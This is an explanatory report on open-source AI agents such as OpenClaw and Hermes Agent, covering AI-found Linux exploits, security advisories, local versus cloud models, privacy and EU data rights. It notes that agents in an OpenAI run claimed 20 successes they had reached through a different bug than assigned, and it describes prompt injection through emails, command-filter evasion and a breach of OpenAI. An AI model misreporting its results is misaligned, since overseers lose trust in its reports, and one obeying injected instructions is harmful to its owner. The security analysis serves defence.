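In October 2026, OpenAI's security team used AI agents to look for bugs in the kernel of Linux, the core of an operating system used in phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the process. One group of agents selected the security-relevant code that an ordinary user can reach, about 7% of more than 40 million lines. A second group read that code and listed 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. Others tried to trigger each bug on an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724, about three quarters. A last group wrote 1,169 working exploits, programs that use a bug to turn an ordinary account into "root", the account with full control of the machine. Some exploits relied on the same bug, so OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws.

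The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw. Two hacking competitions have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind. Someone with much less money could also produce exploits. The same system wrote 21 for $32,936 on a hardened version of the kernel adapted from a Google contest.

OpenAI has an interest in such numbers, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* compares the report to guerrilla marketing for a model that OpenAI hadn't yet named. The agents claimed 200 successes in an early run, but human reviewers found that in 20 of these the agents had reached root through a different bug from the one assigned.

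The kernel's public records support the same conclusion, however. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of its main developers, showed a slide of the vulnerabilities recorded for each release. TechSpot reports an average of about 500 up to version 6.19 and more than 1,500 for version 7.2, with AI finding most of the recent ones. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* puts version 7.2 at nearly 2,000. Many of these bugs may be years old, and the code did not become three or four times worse in that time.

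All 948 exploits require the attacker to already have access to an ordinary account on the machine. An agent that obeys an instruction hidden in an email can give the attacker that access, because it runs commands under its owner's account.

At these prices both attackers and defenders can afford to look for flaws. So far the companies that build the strongest models have used them to look first and report what they found. OpenAI expects this head start to be short. It believes that within a few years frontier models will probably be able to find whatever vulnerabilities a project has, and weaker models may be able to write the exploit once somebody discloses the flaw.

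### What reviewers found in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is probably the best case for studying a public-code agent that many people want to break. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) examined 470 security advisories, the notices in which a project describes a flaw, from 31 January to 15 April 2026. They sorted the advisories by the faulty part of the program and the kind of attack, and used the fixes as evidence of what had gone wrong. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit. Another 150 arrived in twelve days at the end of February, while the maintainers were still merging the first fixes, and 247 more followed by mid-April.

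Just over half of the flaws were in two places. The gateway, which passes messages between all the other parts, had 121, including 7 critical and 47 high-severity flaws. The connections to messaging apps had 119, mostly from one repeated mistake. Each of the 15 connections had its own check for whether a sender was on the owner's list of approved people, and many of these checks relied on details that users can change in the messaging app. A stranger who copied the right details could in effect pass for the owner.

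Another 77 concerned the rules about which commands the agent may run. OpenClaw identified a command by analysing its text, but an attacker can write the same command in many ways, such as breaking it across two lines, abbreviating an option, or calling it through BusyBox, a single program that contains many common commands. Reviewers kept finding new variants.

Anderson's model requires flaws to be independent, but these flaws are not, and that can help either side. One redesign could remove many related bugs, but attackers can also use one published bug to look for others like it. Anderson's example is the processors that protect cash-machine PINs, which few outsiders looked at for some twenty years. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

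Suwansathit and colleagues also found three advisories, none of them critical, describing flaws that together would let an attacker without a login get from a model's tool call to running commands on the owner's machine. They argue that the underlying problem is that each part of OpenClaw makes its own decisions about trust, so fixing one part does little against an attack that combines several.

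Of the 470 advisories, 11 (about 2%) concern the text that the model receives, which is where prompt injection happens. Reviewers of public code are good at finding the flaws described in the other 98%. The 2% share doesn't measure how serious prompt injection is, because advisories mostly record errors that programmers can correct.

Many of those reviewers didn't charge OpenClaw, and security companies could use their findings as advertising. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* covers a set that the vendor Endor Labs found and OpenClaw patched in February. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort promoted a rival vendor's tally the same month, while complaining that millions of people were running OpenClaw and very few were auditing it. A little-known project offers these companies less publicity, so it can't expect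 the same free review.

### The September audit

In September 2026 OpenClaw announced that Trail of Bits, a security firm, had finished a broad audit sponsored by OpenAI. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of OpenClaw's own recap, reports that the auditors searched with AI and had people check the results. They confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. OpenClaw has fixed everything that needed action, in both its newest release and the slower-moving one for users who want stability.

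The recurring causes are typical of agents:

- One request from the user often sets off several steps, and the limits on the first step did not always carry over to the later ones.
- The same thing could have several internal names, and the program treated them inconsistently.
- The program checked one resource or action and then used a different one.
- An agent that ran for a long time could keep an access right after its owner had withdrawn it.

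The low severity suggests that earlier reviewers had removed the worst bugs, as Anderson's model would predict. But the audit and the spring's advisories came from different searches, and their severity ratings may not be comparable. The causes resemble the problem Suwansathit and colleagues described in April, in which each part made its own decisions about trust. Public review seems to have removed individual flaws faster than it changed the design that produces them.

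OpenAI had ties to the OpenClaw Foundation, so it was not a disinterested sponsor. It is hard to know how Claude Code or another closed agent would have done under the same scrutiny. Makers of closed agents can keep flaws private, so OpenClaw's long list of advisories is not evidence that it is less secure.

### Finding is cheap and fixing is slow

Maintainers spend time on security reports even when the reports are wrong. Steinberger counted 1,309 reports to OpenClaw between 10 January and 30 April. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 that claimed to be critical, they rejected 95. Some reports described normal behaviour as a flaw, such as the agent running commands. Steinberger writes that maintainers could stop everything for a security report five times a year, but not fifteen times a day. In January the maintainers of curl, a widely used download program,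 ended their bug bounty, which paid people for finding flaws, because so many of the reports sounded technical but contained nothing usable.

OpenAI sponsored the audit through a programme it started with Trail of Bits in June 2026 to deal with this problem. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that security engineers reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, correct the severity and help to write the fix before they contact a maintainer. A chosen project gets an engineer for a week, plus six months of ChatGPT Pro. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week the engineers submitted 64 sets of changes to 19 projects, and the maintainers had already accepted 37. The volunteers behind aiohttp, a networking library, fixed eight problems within hours.

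The programme's later totals are less encouraging. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* listed 2,055 issues in 72 codebases by early November. Nobody had yet written a patch for 1,376 of them (67%), and the projects had accepted fixes for 472 (23%). Although the programme was well funded and had expert staff, it found far more bugs than were fixed. Trail of Bits had already said in June that finding bugs was now the easy part.

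Maintainers can spend less time on bad reports by writing down what their project does and does not regard as a security problem. Trail of Bits found that this improves AI-generated reports a lot, and in one cryptography library it sharply reduced false alarms. OpenClaw has a similar file, which maintainers cite when they close a bad report. Projects can also expose less code to attack, as OpenClaw did by moving functions out of its core and into optional plugins. Anthropic tried a related approach with Claude, which flagged 493 issues in 25 open-source projects. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the researcher Halvar Flake, who calls reducing the attack surface the one thing that "reliably works".

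Companies that sell closed software can also be slow to fix bugs. Anderson cites a study of IBM's mainframes in which the company fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them, and describes vendors who kept quiet about flaws until television coverage forced them to act. But a company can pay people to do dull work, while volunteers tend to fix what annoys them. Patch the Planet chooses projects that many others depend on, so it leaves out most agent skills.

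### Fixes as clues, and copies nobody updates

An open project has to publish its security fixes. When OpenClaw's maintainers fix a vulnerability, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was. Publishing the fix protects users who install it but puts users who don't in more danger than before.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla, whose argument Anderson summarises, concluded from this that if bugs are truly independent, fixing them publicly might do more harm than good. In the earlier example, attackers needed about 1,000 hours to find a flaw. If defenders spend another 1,000 hours finding and fixing one bug, attackers will need about 1,100 hours to find a flaw in the updated program, 10% more than before. But because the fix is public, attackers might need only an afternoon to find the flaw in a copy that nobody has updated.

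The argument is weaker if attackers and defenders tend to find the same bugs, because each fix then removes something that attackers would soon have found. The evidence is mixed. When OpenAI finished checking its Linux results after ten days, kernel developers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing patches for 43. People were publicly reporting or discussing another 299. TechRadar takes the patched flaws as a sign that not all 948 were new. If the flaws being patched, reported or discussed weren't new either, other people had found up to 43% of the total at about the same time. But Pumfleet complains that each AI security tool finds different flaws in Cal.com, and Trail of Bits quotes a maintainer who received 9 new vulnerabilities in four days, after an audit the year before and countless AI reports.

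Old copies of public code are common even in organisations with security staff. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* recounts how researchers from a start-up, Hacktron, got into OpenAI in July 2026. The company's discussion forum used an outdated copy of libheif, a library for reading image files. A version of Claude Opus 5 with fewer restrictions for authorised researchers wrote an exploit for it after Opus 4.8 had failed. The researchers uploaded a malicious profile picture, took over the forum's server, and used a separate flaw in the login system to reach employees' accounts and OpenAI's private code. They reported it and received $6,500.

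People who run their own agents are less likely to keep up with security fixes. In February, Infosecurity Magazine reported that exploit code was public for three high-severity OpenClaw flaws, while many installations were open to the internet. Owners also have a decent reason to delay updates, because new versions can break things. OpenClaw has published posts about a "rough week" around two April releases and about why updates were hard to get right, and it now maintains a slower release channel for important work. Anyone who has modified a copy has to merge each security fix by hand.

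A company that hosts an agent can repair every customer's copy on the same day, before most attackers have looked at the fix. This may be the strongest security argument for commercial services, though it has little to do with secrecy. Open-source agents can have the same advantage when they are hosted, as when Nous Research hosts Hermes Agent for its subscribers, but those subscribers then don't run the agent on their own hardware.

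## Local operation: what stays on the machine and what leaves it

Hermes Agent has the same code and licence whether it runs on Nous Research's servers or on its owner's laptop, but where the owner's data goes depends on which computer runs the harness and which runs the model. Writers call several combinations of the two "local". Geeky Gadgets' *Why Your Next AI Assistant Should Run Directly on Your Own Computer* defines local agents as systems on personal devices, but includes rented virtual servers among the places to run them and Claude Sonnet among the models.

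Three arrangements are common:

- The harness runs on the owner's machine and sends its prompts to a rented model. The default OpenClaw installation works this way. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, calls it "local execution, remote reasoning".
- The harness and the model both run on the owner's machine, for example OpenClaw with a model that Ollama runs.
- Somebody else hosts an open-source harness, as Nous Research does for its subscribers, usually with a rented model.

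Renting the model is by far the most common arrangement. Saad-Falcon and Narayan (2026) write in *From Minions to OpenJarvis* that in almost every framework for personal agents, the local part is a thin layer that coordinates the work, while the model runs in someone else's data centre. They are Stanford researchers who built a local alternative, so they may have an interest in this claim, but the defaults of the popular agents support it.

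### "Summarise my unread email"

If an owner sends this request through Telegram, Telegram carries both the request and the summary in every arrangement. The mail provider, which already has the emails, always sends them to the harness. An owner who types the request at the computer can avoid using Telegram.

With a rented model, every prompt in the agent's loop goes to the model company. The harness fetches the emails with a password that stays on the machine, but the next prompt contains their full text, including what other people wrote. It also contains the owner's preferences and recent notes, which are unrelated to the request. Encryption protects the text in transit, but the company has to decrypt it to run the model. The company's terms determine what it may keep afterwards. If the owner reaches the model through Nous Portal, Nous Research also handles the text.

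With a local model the steps are the same, except that the harness sends the prompt to another program on the same computer. No model company is involved, and once the emails have arrived the owner could unplug the network cable and still get a summary. But the agent's other tools can still send things out. If it opens a link in an email, the website's operator can tell that somebody did. If it searches the web, a search company gets the query. When Ollama added support for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, it included a web search whose code was not public, and aittalam could not see where the queries went. Ollama had an "airplane mode" that stopped the queries from being sent, but it was off by default.

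aittalam now runs SearXNG, a free program that passes queries to many search engines and keeps no logs, on a Raspberry Pi, a very small and cheap computer. The search engines still receive the queries, but the owner can see which engines and switch off any of them. For encyclopaedic questions even that is unnecessary, because the whole text of Wikipedia is available as a single file of about 50 GB that an agent can search offline.

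With a hosted harness, the host has nearly everything.

| | Harness at home, rented model | Harness and model at home | Hosted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the emails | Mail provider, model company | Mail provider | Mail provider, host, usually a model company |
| Memory files | On the owner's disk, with copies to the model company in the prompt | On the owner's disk | On the host's disk, with copies to any model company |
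| Password or key to the mailbox | On the owner's disk | On the owner's disk | On the host's disk |
| Record of what the agent did | On the owner's disk; the model company also sees each step | On the owner's disk | On the host's disk |

The owner of a hosted agent can read the harness's public code but can't easily check that the host is running that code.

### How much memory a model needs

Whether an owner can run the model at home depends mostly on memory. A model's size in bytes is its number of weights, also called parameters, times the bits used to store each one, divided by the eight bits in a byte. Developers often train and release models at 16 bits per weight. At that precision, a model with 27 billion weights takes 54 GB. Quantisation rounds each weight to fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes 27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB, and one with 2.8 trillion weights takes 1.4 TB.

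Real files are somewhat larger because they contain extra numbers for undoing the rounding and usually keep the most sensitive weights at higher precision. The table compares the formula with three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 that Lasn ran on a laptop in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026), and with two other models.

| Model | Parameters | Formula, 4 bits | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 4.0 GB | 4.6 GB |
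| Gemma 4 12B | 11.95 billion | 6.0 GB | 7.2 GB |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 25.2 billion | 12.6 GB | 14.6 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | About 18 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | About 1,560 GB |

The figure for Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes from Meswani's *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (2026), which promotes Microsoft's software for running models on a personal computer. Rounding can go below 4 bits, with some loss of quality. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) describes how a developer fit DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, into 80.8 GB by storing most of it at about 2 bits. But the benchmark score quoted for that model is for the full version.

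The model also needs working memory to store intermediate results for each token it has read, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the text for every new token. According to Meswani, Qwen3.8-27B can handle up to 64,000 tokens on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and needs 32 GB or more for longer texts, up to its limit of 262,000 tokens. Agents can need this extra memory because the harness sends the whole conversation with every step.

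Running out of this space can be hard to notice. aittalam asked a local agent how many stars a GitHub project had. The project's page was longer than Ollama's default limit at the time, which was 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. Ollama cut the prompt without warning, removing the original question, and the agent explained how to install the software instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a summary of a dozen long unread emails could get a sensible one that covers only four of them.

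A local model shares memory with everything else running on the computer. Lasn's laptop had 36 GB, but other jobs left only 6 to 11 GB free. Loading a 10 GB model made the system kill some of those jobs, so Lasn ran about half of the tests only on the smallest model.

Speed depends on how fast the machine can read its memory, because the processor has to read every weight it uses to produce one token. Saad-Falcon and Narayan put Apple's chips at around 500 GB per second, against 4,800 to 8,000 for data-centre chips. At Apple's speed, an 18 GB model can normally write at most about 28 tokens a second. One way around this limit, which Meswani describes, is to have a tiny model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check them together. Another is the "mixture of experts" design of Gemma 4 26B A4B, which uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token. It was the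 largest of Lasn's three models and also the fastest. The whole file still has to fit in memory.

### What "three months behind" measures

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), he used one fixed version of a benchmark index so that scores from different months are comparable. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points and the best closed one, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. A closed model had first reached 337 points 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January.

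These comparisons cover models of any size, and the best ones are enormous. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls it by far the largest open-weight model of its day. At 1.56 TB, it would fill 65 graphics cards with 24 GB each. An owner can download the file but would have to rent a data centre to run it, so the model would again be on somebody else's computer.

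In September, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, measured how far open models that can run locally trail the top score. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 10 points below the top. The best that fits on a single graphics card scored 40, 23 points below the top.

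The second number already looks out of date. In August, Willison (2026) pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the Qwen model was one point behind two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Mozilla's chart apparently leaves out the Qwen model. If the scores are comparable, a model running on a single graphics card can now do about as well as one running on Mozilla's single server.

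The delay for a home computer is probably closer to a year than to three months. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Artificial Analysis found in April 2026 that models such as Qwen3.5 27B, answering without extended reasoning, matched the scores of the leading reasoning models from less than a year before. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be longer.

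### How well agents work with small models

An index score mostly measures how well a model answers questions. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, tested what happens to a working agent when its owner swaps the model. They ran OpenClaw and Hermes Agent first with Claude Opus 4.6 and then with Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and changed nothing else. The benchmarks included PinchBench, which consists of everyday assistant tasks, and GAIA, which needs longer chains of reasoning.

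| Percentage of tasks correct | PinchBench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.0 | 58.0 |
| OpenClaw with Qwen3.5-9B | 62.3 | 19.2 |
| OpenJarvis with Qwen3.5-9B | 88.4 | 41.5 |
| Hermes Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.5 | 55.1 |
| Hermes Agent with Qwen3.5-9B | 68.7 | 22.4 |

The researchers adapted the prompts, tool descriptions and settings of their own harness, OpenJarvis, to the small model without retraining the model. This recovered more than three quarters of the loss on PinchBench but only a little over half on GAIA. Much of a small model's apparent weakness therefore comes from using a harness written for a strong model. The researchers attribute the remaining loss on GAIA to reasoning that a model of this size can't do.

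The best local model in the study, with 122 billion parameters, averaged 80.3% over eight benchmarks, compared with 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It needs at least 61 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits only on expensive personal machines. The researchers also had a frontier model read records of the small agent's failures and propose changes, including further training. After this tuning, Qwen3.5-9B scored 100% on PinchBench. That score may overstate the agent's ability, because the examples used to accept or reject changes included parts of standard benchmarks. The owner would also have to send some of the agent's records to the cloud during tuning.

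The experiments in aittalam's *Own your AI agent* are much smaller, but they make it easy to see how the agents fail. aittalam gave several Qwen models a birth date to find, in a file named birthdays.csv, with one tool for listing files and another for reading them:

- The model with 0.6 billion parameters ignored the tools and replied that it had no access to the date. On another run it invented one. It found the answer only after a hint that all but named the file.
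- The model with 0.8 billion parameters, six months newer, needed only a hint to look on the disk. It tried the wrong file type, widened its search and picked the right file.
- The model with 9 billion parameters needed no hint.

Then aittalam put Alan Turing's date of death in the file and asked the 9-billion-parameter model for his date of birth. The model ignored the file and answered from its training until aittalam told it to trust the tool. This behaviour guards against errors in the file, but it could also produce the wrong birthday for a friend who shares a famous person's name. The same model wrote a good summary of problems recorded in aittalam's notes, a task similar to summarising email.

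Lasn's November tests are consistent with this. All three Gemma models made the right tool calls, or correctly made none, on at least 13 of 14 questions. Only the smallest model attempted multi-step tasks. It completed 3 of 6, or 5 of 6 when it could write out its reasoning first. But extra reasoning made the largest model worse at programming. It wrote 10 of 10 functions correctly in 51 seconds without the extra reasoning, and 5 of 10 in 14 minutes with it.

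On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on longer programming work through a command line, Qwen3.8-27B has a published score of 73.0%. GPT-6 Astra led one public ranking of the test in September with 87.27%. The two results come from different harnesses, so they are only roughly comparable.

It is less clear whether small models are easier to trick with prompt injection. A small model may be worse at telling its owner's instructions from an attacker's, but it is also worse at carrying out the attack. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues introduced AgentDojo, now a widely used test of prompt injection, and found that more capable models were generally easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task. The large laboratories have since trained their models to resist these attacks. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported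 that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using American frontier models. DeepSeek's models are far too big for a laptop, so the difference presumably comes from training rather than size.

Limited working memory could make prompt injection more dangerous on a home computer. If the software cuts a long prompt, as it did in aittalam's test, it may remove the owner's instructions and leave the stranger's email. The harness can reach the same files whichever model it uses, so a successful injection is no less harmful with a local model.

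### What local models cost

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that a query to their best local model costs about a thousandth of a cent, roughly 800 times less than the $0.009 for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison counts only fees to model companies, not the computer or electricity. At 100 queries a day, Claude would cost about $330 a year, so a $2,500 graphics card would take more than seven years to pay for itself. They also write that heavy users spend thousands of dollars a year on their assistants. For those users, the card might pay for itself in about a year, and anyone who already owns a suitable laptop pays only for electricity.

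Companies that sell local AI report larger savings. Lovelace AI's *Lovelace Shows That Local Models Can Match the Best Cloud-Based Agentic Systems* (2026) puts the cost of a research report at about $7 with a cloud service and one cent of electricity with the company's own product and a local Gemma 4. This again leaves out the cost of the hardware, and Lovelace chose the 18 test cases.

Jeffrey Morgan, the chief executive of Ollama, has an obvious interest in the matter. Morgan (2026) writes in *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models* that DeepSeek V4 Flash comes within 0.6 points of Claude Opus 5 on coding at about a thirteenth of the cost. One of Ollama's customers, a financial technology company, cut its token spending by 30% when it moved most engineering work to open models. But engineers who used the most expensive models by default accounted for 85% of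 that company's spending, so cheaper closed models might have saved money too. These comparisons also cover open models in general, many of which run on a provider's servers.

Running an agent locally also takes the owner's time. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* lists the work an organisation takes on when it runs its own models, including security, software updates and legal compliance. In a household, the owner has to do that work. In Tom's Guide's *Ditch the data center*, a reviewer who ran Hermes Agent with Qwen 3.8 27B on a new laptop found it slower than a cloud agent but thought the privacy was worth the wait. Saad-Falcon and colleagues instead found that local agents finished whole tasks about four times as fast as cloud agents, though the cloud could be quicker for single questions. The hardware probably explains much of the difference.

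### Splitting the work between home and cloud

Many requests are easy, so an agent could handle those on the user's machine and send only the hard ones to the cloud. Saad-Falcon and Narayan found that at least one local model could correctly answer 88.7% of single chat and reasoning questions, and the best one alone answered 71.3%. They estimate that sending each question to the cheapest model that can handle it would cut energy use and cost by 60 to 80% compared with sending everything to the cloud. However, they tested single questions, and they say cloud models still do better at coding and web browser tasks.

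Their earlier system, Minions, splits a single task between a cloud model and a local one. The cloud model breaks a question about a long document into small pieces, the local model looks up each piece in the document, and the cloud model combines the answers. Minions was mainly a way to save money, and it kept 97.9% of the accuracy of GPT-4o, a leading cloud model of 2024, at less than a fifth of the cost. The cloud company receives whatever the local model extracts from the document, but not the document itself.

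Yixuan Li, a master's student at Imperial College London, designed a split with privacy as the main aim. One of Li's supervisors works at Microsoft, which published the account in November 2026 as *Building a Privacy-Aware Personal Agent with Microsoft Foundry Local*. A local model, Qwen 2.5 7B, plans the work and reads the owner's calendar, emails and documents. For some subtasks the agent then asks DeepSeek V4 Pro, in the cloud, to improve the local result:

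1. Software replaces names, email addresses and other sensitive values with placeholders such as PERSON_1. The list that connects placeholders to real values stays on the device.
2. The subtask stays local if the replacement fails, if the text contains a critical secret, or if the agent has used up its allowance of cloud calls.
3. Otherwise the agent compares a rough score, based on the local model's confidence and the type of task, with a fixed threshold to decide whether to ask the cloud.
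4. The agent checks the reply for leaked values, invented placeholders and lost citations. If a check fails, it keeps the local result.

The cloud model receives an identifier, the type of task, the redacted instruction, the redacted context and some rules such as "preserve citations", but never the raw files. Li ran the system 405 times on three kinds of invented office work. In the first, the agent had to find the current commercial terms when signed contracts, older agreements and drafts disagreed. In the second, it prepared a meeting briefing, and in the third, it checked whether a record met the conditions for archiving and wrote a note. Li reports that help from the cloud model improved the quality of the work while the raw sensitive data stayed on the device.

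Redaction removes names but leaves the events described, which can be enough to identify those involved. An email about a finance director who resigns two days before the annual results, for example, may reveal the company to anyone who follows the news. Redaction also works only if the software detects everything sensitive, which is easier in an invented workspace than in a real inbox.

Perplexity, an AI search company, now sells Mac software that splits work between the computer and the cloud in a similar way. According to Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*, a classifier suggests which files should stay on the computer, and the user can review and correct the list before the work starts. The company recommends at least 32 GB of memory. Jon Staff, who runs its Mac products, told Engadget that output from frontier models alone is almost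 always better.

### Cloud servers that users can check

Some companies want to give users the large model and keep the operator from reading the text. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone. Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp followed in 2025. They rely on remote attestation, a way for a device to check which software a distant server is running before it sends anything. In outline it works like this:

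1. The chip maker puts a secret key into each processor at the factory and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads.
3. The processor signs that hash with its secret key, together with a new public key for encrypting messages to this server. The other half of the new key never leaves the protected part of the machine.
4. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the hash on a list of approved releases. If both are in order, it encrypts the request with the new key and sends it.

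The company's staff can see encrypted traffic but not the emails inside. Apple records each release of the server software in a public log, lets outside researchers inspect it, and designed the servers to keep nothing after they answer. The Minions group built a version on Nvidia's H100 chips. Saad-Falcon and Narayan report that even administrators with full control of the cloud machine could not read the text.

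An owner who relies on this has to trust the chip maker, which designed the protection and issued the keys. The protection is weaker against people with physical access to the server, such as those who run the data centre. In 2025 university researchers recovered secret keys from protected programs on Intel and AMD servers by attaching a device to the memory. The owner also has to trust whoever reviewed the published software, since a matching hash proves only that the server runs a particular program. The check runs on the owner's device, and Apple, for example, wrote both the server software and the code on the phone that approves it.

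For someone without a 24 GB graphics card, running the harness at home and an attested model in the cloud may be the most private way to have a large model summarise an inbox. The protection covers only the model's server, so if the agent looks up a name from one of the emails, the search company receives the name.

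## Data ownership: possession, control and legal rights

When Steinberger promised that OpenClaw would remain a place for people who want to own their data, he could have meant any of three things by "own". Possession means that the only copy is on the owner's disk. Control means that the owner decides who uses the data and for what. A legal right lets a person require someone else to, for example, delete the data or hand over a copy.

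People often have possession of data, control over it or legal rights to it without having the other two. Someone who keeps a diary in a hosted assistant doesn't have the only copy and has little control over it, but in the European Union can usually make the company delete it. A freelancer who keeps a client's contracts on a private laptop possesses the files but may have no right to share them with anyone, or with a model.

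### Why the law has no general owner for data

Property law developed around things that only one person can have at a time. Copying someone's address book, unlike stealing their bicycle, leaves them with everything they had. It would also be hard to say who owns data. Suppose Anna writes to Ben about Carla's illness. The message concerns all three, and if each had a property right in it, Ben would need permission from both Anna and Carla before mentioning it to a doctor.

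Most legal systems have no general property right in data and protect particular kinds of information instead. Copyright covers the wording of an email but not the facts in it. Trade secret law covers confidential business information, provided the business takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Contracts bind the people who sign them. Data protection law gives people rights over information about themselves, whoever holds it.

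Legal rights over personal data are stronger than ownership in one respect. People who have given a company their data can still demand a copy and often its deletion, whereas someone who sells a bicycle can't demand it back. These rights are weaker than ownership in another respect, because they rarely stop other people from using the same facts.

### What European law gives users

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains three rights that matter for agents:

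- **Access** (Article 15). A company must tell people what personal data it holds about them and give them a copy, normally within a month. This includes conclusions that the company has drawn about them.
- **Erasure** (Article 17). A company must delete personal data on request in certain situations, for example when it no longer needs the data or when the person withdraws the consent it relied on. One exception covers data that somebody needs for a legal claim.
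- **Portability** (Article 20). People can take the data they "provided" to another service in a machine-readable format, if the company relied on their consent or on a contract. European regulators count data that a company records from someone's activity, but not what it infers from that activity.

The rights of access, deletion and portability usually all apply to a prompt in which users write about themselves. Portability is harder to apply to an assistant's memory. A user who wrote "I am a vegetarian" provided that fact and can take it elsewhere. If the assistant noted "seems anxious about money", the user can see the note and ask for its deletion, but portability probably doesn't cover it.

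A user's right to see an agent's action logs is even less certain. In *J.M. v Pankki S* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a bank customer had a right to learn when and why the bank's staff had looked at his data, though not normally which employees had looked. By analogy, a user could ask a hosted agent's maker when and why the agent opened their records, but the case concerned access by bank employees, not an agent's tool calls.

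The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, also covers non-personal data, so businesses can rely on the Act too. Cloud providers must let customers leave with at most two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027 they may not charge for the move. Customers can take the data they put in, the output, and the data about their use, except for the provider's trade secrets. These rules probably cover hosted agents. But a provider might call its profile of a customer a trade secret, and no rule requires rival agents to be designed to make good use of the exported data.

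The United States has no general federal equivalent, although California and some other states give residents rights to see and delete their data. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home with a local model already has everything on their own disk, so these rights matter mainly for copies that other companies hold.

### Who holds each kind of data

The table compares a commercial assistant that runs on its maker's servers with OpenClaw running at home and using a rented model. If the model also ran at home, the model company would hold no copies of the data.

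| Data | Hosted assistant | OpenClaw at home, rented model | What the GDPR gives against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the agent reads | The company has whatever the agent opened | Originals on the owner's disk; the model company gets the parts that enter a prompt | Access and erasure for personal data; portability if the user supplied it |
| Prompts and replies | The company | Transcript on disk; a copy at the model company for as long as its terms allow | Access and erasure; portability at least for what the user wrote |
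| Memory | The company | Text files on disk, which the harness copies into prompts | Access and erasure; portability for what the user told the agent |
| Action logs | The company | On disk; the model company sees the tool calls that its model requests | Probably access |
| Credentials | The company keeps the keys to connected accounts | On disk | Hardly relevant, since the user can cancel a key and issue another |
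| Inferred profile | The company, perhaps out of the user's sight | In the memory files; the model company could infer its own from the prompts | Access and erasure, probably not portability |

The largest difference is in users' access to the profile an assistant builds of them. Users of a hosted assistant have to ask what the company has concluded about them, whereas an OpenClaw owner can open the profile as a file and correct it.

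### Memory files, and moving to another agent

According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the memory files are in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and lists, so other programs can read them. An optional file, which OpenClaw described in May, records the owner's preferences and relationships as instructions to the agent.

OpenClaw's full conversation history is now harder to read. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that the new version, released at the end of August, moved sessions and transcripts into SQLite, a common database format. Free programs can open such a database, but a text editor can't show it properly. Owners who go back to an older release must first restore their archived transcripts, and the older release won't show conversations that began after the upgrade. Although the data stays on the owner's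 disk, its format limits which versions of the program can use it.

Some of this data is easy to move to another agent. Hermes Agent has a command that imports memories, skills and access keys from OpenClaw, but its main memory holds only about a page, so an owner with long notes must choose what to leave out. Skills also move easily and should work if the new harness has the tools they mention. Transcripts need a converter because each harness arranges its database differently.

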